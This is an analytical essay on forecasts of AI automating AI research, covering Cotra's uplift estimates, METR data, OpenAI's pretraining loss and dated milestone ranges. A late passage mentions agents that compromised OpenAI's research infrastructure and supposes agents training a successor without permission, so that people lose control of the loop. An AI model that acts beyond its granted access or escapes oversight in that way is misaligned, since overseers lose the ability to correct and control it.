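Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much more striking conclusion from the same report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, she argues, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by about ten:

| Step | Main assumption | Speed-up |
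|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | The index is a fair measure of capability, and AI caused the speed-up | 2 times |
| Finding better algorithms | Training runs grew no faster than before, so better algorithms supplied all of the extra progress | 2.5–3 times, which Cotra widens to 2–3 |
| Researchers' labour at the start | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grew no faster than before | 4–9 times |
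| Researchers' labour now | Each improvement takes more work to find than the last | about 10 times |

The second row follows from arithmetic. Suppose two-thirds of earlier progress came from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If the total doubles while training runs still contribute one-third of the earlier total, algorithms have to contribute five-thirds of it, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If each had contributed half, the factor would be 3.

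In the third row, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so doubling progress in algorithms takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The last step is the least precise. Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the first three steps give only 2.6 to 3.2 times the labour. Tadepalli's objection also lowers this multiple. But if experiment compute grew in step with the extra labour, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough at the start. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of software progress can change by nearly a factor of ten when some of their assumptions are relaxed.

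Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak support. In METR's (2026) survey about AI tools, people said AI had made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They expected the increase in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

Experiments are a better way to measure uplift, and METR has begun to run them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a task with a clear score, which suits AI especially well, and nobody worked without AI.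 But a gain of that size from a newer model makes a rapid rise in uplift believable.

An uplift of about 3 to 6 seems more likely than 10 for the models Anthropic was using in the autumn. That is still very large, and more than most researchers expected a year earlier.

Cotra also warns that the process could compound, because better models speed up the work on their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson reasons that labour has grown much faster without a matching rise in compute, so compute can't have been a severe bottleneck so far. If Tadepalli's account is right, experiment compute rose as well, which weakens that reasoning. Davidson still considers a later shortage of compute plausible, but expects full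 automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI has published a different indicator of its progress, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

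How many times faster the new pace is than the old one depends on how the analyst fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about 4 to 10. The old pace was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the loss had fallen twice as fast in those years, the new pace would be only three and a half times the old one.

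gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, proposes an explanation that needs very little AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described one of the new models, Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw's account fits the timing well, since Spud arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in the line.

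The loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the capabilities index. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but METR saw no matching change in the trend of two capability indexes. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A company could improve that skill while its loss hardly changed, or lower its loss while that skill hardly changed. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less than its usual research. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026,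 though less clearly.

OpenAI's data show that pretraining has started to improve quickly again, but not that AI caused the improvement. A forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more relevant. He thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

### What the dated forecasts mean

Forecasters give dates that look similar for quite different events:

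| Forecast | Date | What would have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Mid-2027 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research |
| Benjamin Todd | End of 2027 | Research there is plausibly near full automation |
| OpenAI, first target | September 2026 | An automated research intern |
| OpenAI, second target | March 2028 | At first, a fully autonomous researcher; now, AI does a significant fraction of research alongside people |
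| AI Futures Project | Some time in 2027 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones |

OpenAI judges that it has met the first target, a research intern that works under human direction. Because that target was for a useful assistant, meeting it is only modest evidence that OpenAI will reach the harder one.

Todd extrapolated Anthropic's published figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve that starts from 1% reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

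Both lines describe work that Claude leads while a person supervises. The share Claude did with no human involvement was still zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Todd's date is therefore a reasonable estimate of when people will stop doing most of the work, but it is much less useful for estimating when they could leave the loop.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changed its view sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The table defines this milestone by a choice between an all-AI team and an all-human team. A lab that preferred the all-AI team might still do better with a mixed one, so it could pass the milestone with many people still working there.

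Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from Anthropic and METR's analysis of it. If Anthropic's recent pace has a temporary cause, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

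A simpler model from August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), forecasts when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI coding tools. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI uplift grows. One version starts with an uplift of 2 and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Uplift then reaches the threshold of 20 in May 2028, after a little over four doublings. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

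Even within the group, forecasts in August varied widely. Kokotajlo's median for this coding milestone was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year.

Many other forecasters have recently been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). This record is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't show that every new date is still too late,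 because forecasters who have just been surprised can overcorrect.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that AI improves in the areas labs deliberately work on. If so, AI could master the research tasks that labs turn into training exercises and stay weaker at the rest. People would keep finding the gaps and building exercises to fill them, at least until AI could do that well too.

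The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to a public scale, to check whether its jump was as large as it appeared. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites his work and explains the concern that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to the tests outsiders use, which would inflate its own version of the index. It also suggests that Mythos Preview did well partly because it was larger than earlier Claude models, and that progress could slow again once model size returned to its trend. METR's later data are evidence against model size being the full explanation, since Anthropic's scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

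Progress could also slow when labs run out of room to expand reinforcement learning. While it uses a small share of a lab's chips, the lab can expand it quickly by moving chips from other work. Going from 1% of the chips to 50% multiplies it fiftyfold, but after that the lab can at most double it without more chips. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In its assessment, METR found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, but dprkay thinks the share of chips may already be too high to double again.

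The cost of running agents could also become a limit. At OpenAI, the heaviest users' daily spending on AI roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15, by dprkay's reading of the company's chart. A few more doublings at that pace would make each researcher's agents extremely expensive, unless the agents became more efficient.

These arguments give good reasons for a range that extends beyond 2027. They don't identify a task that will need people permanently.

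### The factory record as an outside view

Car makers had largely automated their body shops by the early 1990s, but people still do most of the work in final assembly more than four decades after Volkswagen opened Hall 54. Someone extrapolating from the body shop would have expected assembly to follow within a few years.

The same mistake is possible in AI research, where code and tuning were the first to change. Software avoids many of the physical obstacles, so the gap between automating the first tasks and the last should be much shorter. As a rough illustration, even if AI labs closed that gap ten times as fast as car plants, 40 years would become four. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026, so under that assumption judgment and rare failures would still need people until about 2030.

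Companies' own targets were also unreliable, as Tesla, GM and Volkswagen found. These cases are famous partly because they went wrong, so they overstate how often such plans fail. They are still a reason to treat a company's date for full automation as closer to the earliest plausible date than to the most likely one.

### Ranges for three thresholds

The dates below are inferences from the evidence on AI labs and the factory record, and no source provides them directly. Each range should contain the true date about four times in five. The dates are for the first leading lab to reach each milestone and assume that no law or agreement pauses the work.

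| Threshold | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People no longer execute research | 2028 | Mid-2027 to 2031 |
| People only set goals and approve | 2029 | Late 2027 to 2035 |
| A lab could run with no people, if others supply its hardware | 2031 | 2028 to 2038 |
| The whole loop could run with no people, including hardware supply | Early 2040s | 2034 to after 2060 |

**People no longer execute research.** AI does at least 95% of the designing, coding, running and analysis, including routine repairs, though people may still choose projects and judge the results. This could happen in 2027 because the work that Claude leads is rising steeply, and it is unlikely to take decades because failed steps are easy to retry. The best guess is later than Todd's date because agents still needed frequent help in the summer of 2026 and the last few percent of the work may contain the failures that are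 hardest to notice.

The estimate should move earlier if researchers rarely have to step in on tasks that would take a person several days, and later if the share of work that AI leads levels off well below 100%, as automation did in final assembly.

**People only set goals and approve.** Here, AI also chooses the projects, decides what would count as an answer and judges results that have no score. People might tell it to build a better coding model within a certain budget, then decide whether to use the result. The range is wide because these decisions take few hours but feedback on them is slow, so neither AI nor its developers get many chances to learn from them. AI was weak at these decisions in the open-ended projects of 2026, although the newest models did much better when they had a measure to work with.

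People will probably leave the loop in capability research first. Safety research could take years longer, since a lab can't easily test whether its conclusions about a dangerous model are right. An earlier date would be more likely if agents completed whole projects without a person rescuing them halfway, and experts rated the results as highly as good human work. A later date would be more likely if agents kept improving their scores while independent experts saw no improvement in the research.

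**A lab could run with no people if others supply its hardware.** The loop would have to keep working through successive generations of models. If each generation has a 90% chance of avoiding problems that only people can solve, the chance that ten in a row avoid them is about 35%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. Hidden failures matter most because a flaw in one model can affect how it builds and checks the next.

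A lab that could remove everyone from the loop might well keep people to approve the work, since approval takes little time and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to keep it. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain alignment still is. The chance that a leading lab runs a loop without human oversight by 2035 is perhaps one in four. Fierce competition would raise that chance, and a rule binding every leading developer would lower it. People might also lose control without deciding to leave, if agents trained a successor without permission. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July did not train a successor, but the incident is a reason to include that possibility in the estimate.

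**The whole loop could run with no people, including hardware supply.** Hardware supply includes replacing failed chips, making new ones, building data centres and keeping the electricity on. This work is mostly physical, so the slow timescale seen in the factory record applies to it much more directly, especially to construction.

Money alone won't remove this obstacle quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. AI companies' revenue is growing fast enough to pay for some of that. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the money has to go to builders and electricians until robots can do their jobs.

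Very capable AI could let people leave the loop sooner by designing better robots and redesigning data centres so that robots can build them, much as FANUC redesigned its motor controller. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If that happened, the best guess for when hardware work will no longer need people should move into the 2030s. The most useful early sign would be a data centre that robots could build and maintain on an unfamiliar site, with no people there for months.
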